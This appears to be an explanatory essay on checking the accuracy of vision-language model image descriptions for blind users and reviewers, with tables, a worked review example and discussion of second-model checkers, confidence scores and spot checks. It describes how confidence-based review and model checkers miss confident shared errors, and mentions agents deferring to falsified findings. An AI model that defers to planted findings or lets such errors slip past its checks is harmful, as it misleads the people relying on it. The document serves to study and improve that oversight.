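Blind and low-vision people use vision-language models to read medicine labels, choose clothes and follow charts, often without being able to see the image. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025) cites a study in which blind participants using an object recogniser noticed only half of its mistakes with common foods, perhaps because many packages have similar shapes and sizes. According to *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026), blind users sometimes treat AI as more authoritative than it is, which makes undetected errors more likely.

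*Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) describes how blind and low-vision people check the descriptions they get. They retake the photograph from another angle, run it through several apps, touch the object or, when the stakes are high, ask a sighted person. They also watch for things that don't belong, such as an accordion in a kitchen. That last check would work badly when an image contradicts expectation. If a photograph shows a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder, a description that wrongly says "parrot" would pass, while a correct one might look like a mistake.

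Chen and colleagues built a tool that makes it easier to compare models. It collects three descriptions of an image from each of three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro), and can merge them into one text that notes every variation, with a summary of where the models agree and disagree. Fifteen blind or low-vision people had up to four minutes per image to point out anything unreliable in the descriptions. The images included blurry photographs, charts and rooms.

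| | One description | List of nine | Merged text and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect claims found | 7 | 42 | 63 |
| Speculative claims found | 11 | 27 | 28 |
| False alarms | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Perceived reliability, out of 7 | 5.8 | 4.8 | 3.9 |

Participants found more errors with the merged text partly because nine descriptions contain more false claims than one. The drop in false alarms is more informative. They fell from 22% of the factual claims participants flagged with one description to 13% with the merged text, so people became more suspicious without becoming less accurate.

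Participants who saw a single description could judge it by little except its style. One trusted the description of a chart because it lacked words like "perhaps", although that chart was among the images whose descriptions had the most factual errors. When participants could compare several descriptions, they based about 95% of their flags on inconsistencies between them. Comparison misses errors that the models share. It can also mislead people when one model reports something the others leave out, as when a participant flagged a correct mention of Romania on a map.

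Models are likely to make the same errors when an image contradicts expectation. In Vo and colleagues' tests, models gave the expected wrong answer 76% of the time on average. If three models each did so at that rate and erred independently, all three would give the wrong answer 44% of the time. They probably do so more often, since the same familiar subjects mislead them all. When that happens, a summary of their answers would list the wrong answer under agreements.

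### A review policy that misses the conflicts

This invented example shows how these weaknesses could affect a review process. A model writes 1,000 reports on images that come with written records. In 60 of them, the image conflicts with the record or with the model's expectation. A reviewer checks the 150 reports with the lowest stated confidence against their images and corrects every error in them. Of these 150 reports, 10 involve a conflict and 140 do not.

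| | Ordinary reports | Conflict reports | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 940 | 60 | 1,000 |
| Wrong before review | 47 | 36 | 83 |
| Errors caught | 35 | 5 | 40 |
| Errors left | 12 | 31 | 43 |

The policy removes nearly half of the errors by checking 15% of the reports, but 31 of the 43 remaining errors (72%) come from the 6% of reports that involve a conflict. The review caught 74% of the ordinary errors and only 14% of the conflict errors, because the model usually stated high confidence when it got a conflict wrong. An unchecked report has a 62% chance of being wrong if it involves a conflict, compared with 1.5% if it doesn't.

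Even this assumes that the reviewer looks at each image and does not defer to the report. If the reviewer only rereads the text and performs like the participants who saw the original puzzle messages, they would reject 22% of wrong reports and 21% of correct ones. The review would then catch about 9 errors instead of 40 and send back about 23 of the 110 correct reports.

### A second model as the checker

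Checking reports with another model is cheaper than using people, and it can help. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) asked people to judge a vision-language model's answers from its explanations, without the image. To warn them when an explanation might not match the image, the study used GPT-4o to split each explanation into visual details and check each one against the image. The visual fidelity score is the share of details that GPT-4o confirmed. In one example, a model said that a photograph showed noon and mentioned shadows from a high sun. GPT-4o confirmed only half of the explanation's details, and the correct answer was afternoon.

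GPT-4o also checked its own explanations. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026), a test of language models as verifiers, cites earlier research showing that models favour their own outputs. Figures from He and colleagues show no clear sign of this. On everyday photographs, right answers scored 0.085 higher than wrong ones when GPT-4o checked itself, 0.080 higher when it checked Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.181 higher when it checked LLaVA. However, these were ordinary questions, on which the two models had no particular reason to make the same mistake.

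When an image conflicts with expectation, a model and its checker may share a reason to make the same mistake. A checker that reads only the report is in the same position as a person who does. A checker that also sees the image may expect a parrot for the same reason the first model did. The report makes this mistake more likely because it contradicts the image and names the expected answer. Text of that kind sharply reduced image-following in Vankadaru and DuTell's tests. The 2026 audit of medical imaging agents also found that the purported source of a falsified finding affected whether agents deferred to it.

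It would probably be safer to ask the checker an open question first, such as which bird is on the pirate's shoulder, and then compare its answer with the report. Newer models should also make better checkers, since the frontier models that Vankadaru and DuTell tested usually followed a clean image. Nobody has measured how often those models make the same errors.

### Showing a number or naming the discrepancy

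The experiment by He and colleagues is the best evidence that a number can help someone who can't see the image. They multiplied visual fidelity by a second score, which measures how well the explanation rules out other answers, and showed the result as a percentage. Thirty participants per dataset saw each version of the display. On everyday photographs, the percentage raised the accuracy of participants' judgements by 11.1 points and lowered the rate at which they believed wrong answers by 15.4 points, compared with the explanation alone. Calling the number "AI confidence" made little difference, but across the scores the researchers tried, calibration error explained about 60% of the variation in participants' accuracy.

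This seems to contradict Villavicencio and colleagues, who found no such benefit from their overall score. One likely reason is that their score came from the model's rating of its own answer, while He and colleagues' score came partly from a second examination of the image.

Using a model's stated confidence to filter out errors can also remove correct answers. In an example from *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* (2026), cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% means discarding more than half of the correct answers, even though the confidence signal is well calibrated. People can also find precise figures hard to interpret and act on, according to *When Should I Trust This?* (2026).

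Naming the discrepancy gives the reader something to act on. When He and colleagues replaced the fidelity number with a list of confirmed and unconfirmed details, participants judged more accurately and believed fewer wrong answers. But participants became less accurate when a list of rival answers that the explanation had not ruled out replaced a number. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), which studied text answers, also describes highlighting inconsistencies as promising but recommends testing it with users first.

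Reading several descriptions takes time, especially for people who use a screen reader and hear the text in order. In Chen and colleagues' study, 13 of the 15 participants found the list of nine descriptions too much to process, and 11 liked the short summary best. False alarms may be less of a burden when the warning names the disagreement, because a reader can dismiss one over the shade of a cushion but follow up one over a dose. For the van, the ideal warning would be "The caption says white, but the van in the photograph looks blue." No study has tested whether overseers act on a warning like that.

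### Showing the image region

A sighted overseer could quickly check the van's colour if the report showed the relevant part of the photograph. *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (2026) tested this with documents by showing participants the region each answer was based on. Participants reliably told correct predictions from incorrect ones, and could often find the right answer from the region alone. They also said they would double-check answers even when the evidence looked strong.

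AI marks on a scan can mislead the person interpreting it. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. In cases where the AI falsely marked a harmless feature, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without the mark, but only 23% with it. For moderately experienced readers the share fell from 60% to 47%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

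The region should therefore work best when the overseer can judge its contents without special training. It can't support a claim that something is absent, such as "no fracture", because there is no single place to show. It also doesn't help blind users, although *Beyond Being Accurate* describes a system that let blind participants explore images by touch, in layers, and made them more sceptical of AI errors.

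### Spot checks

Routine spot checks are done regardless of the model's stated confidence, so they can reveal errors that it makes with full confidence. The nearest evidence is Li and Steyvers' finding that people adjust their trust when they learn the outcomes, but their participants received feedback on every trial, whereas spot checks would provide it on only a small share of reports.

In the review example, the 850 reports left unchecked after the low-confidence review contain 43 errors. If each further check takes three minutes, we can compare the time spent on random checks with the time spent checking reports flagged by a conflict detector that catches 80% of conflicts but also flags some ordinary reports.

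| Further checks | Reports checked | Errors found | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 120 | 6 | 6 hours |
| Detector that flags 10% of ordinary reports | 120 | 26 | 6 hours |
| Detector that flags 30% of ordinary reports | 280 | 28 | 14 hours |

In the same six hours, the better detector finds four times as many errors as random checks do. However, the detector's accuracy is assumed. Results for the closed models in He and Chen's tests suggest that a false-alarm rate near 30% is realistic.

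Random checks are a poor way to catch errors, but they can show which kinds of reports contain most of them. Over time, 500 random checks of such reports would include about 29 conflicts, about 18 of them with errors, and about 471 ordinary reports, about 7 of them with errors. If the reviewer records which reports involved a conflict, that is enough to show that conflicts need separate treatment. Radiologists often followed wrong suggestions even with the mammogram in view, so the reviewer should also look at the image and write down an answer before reading the model's.
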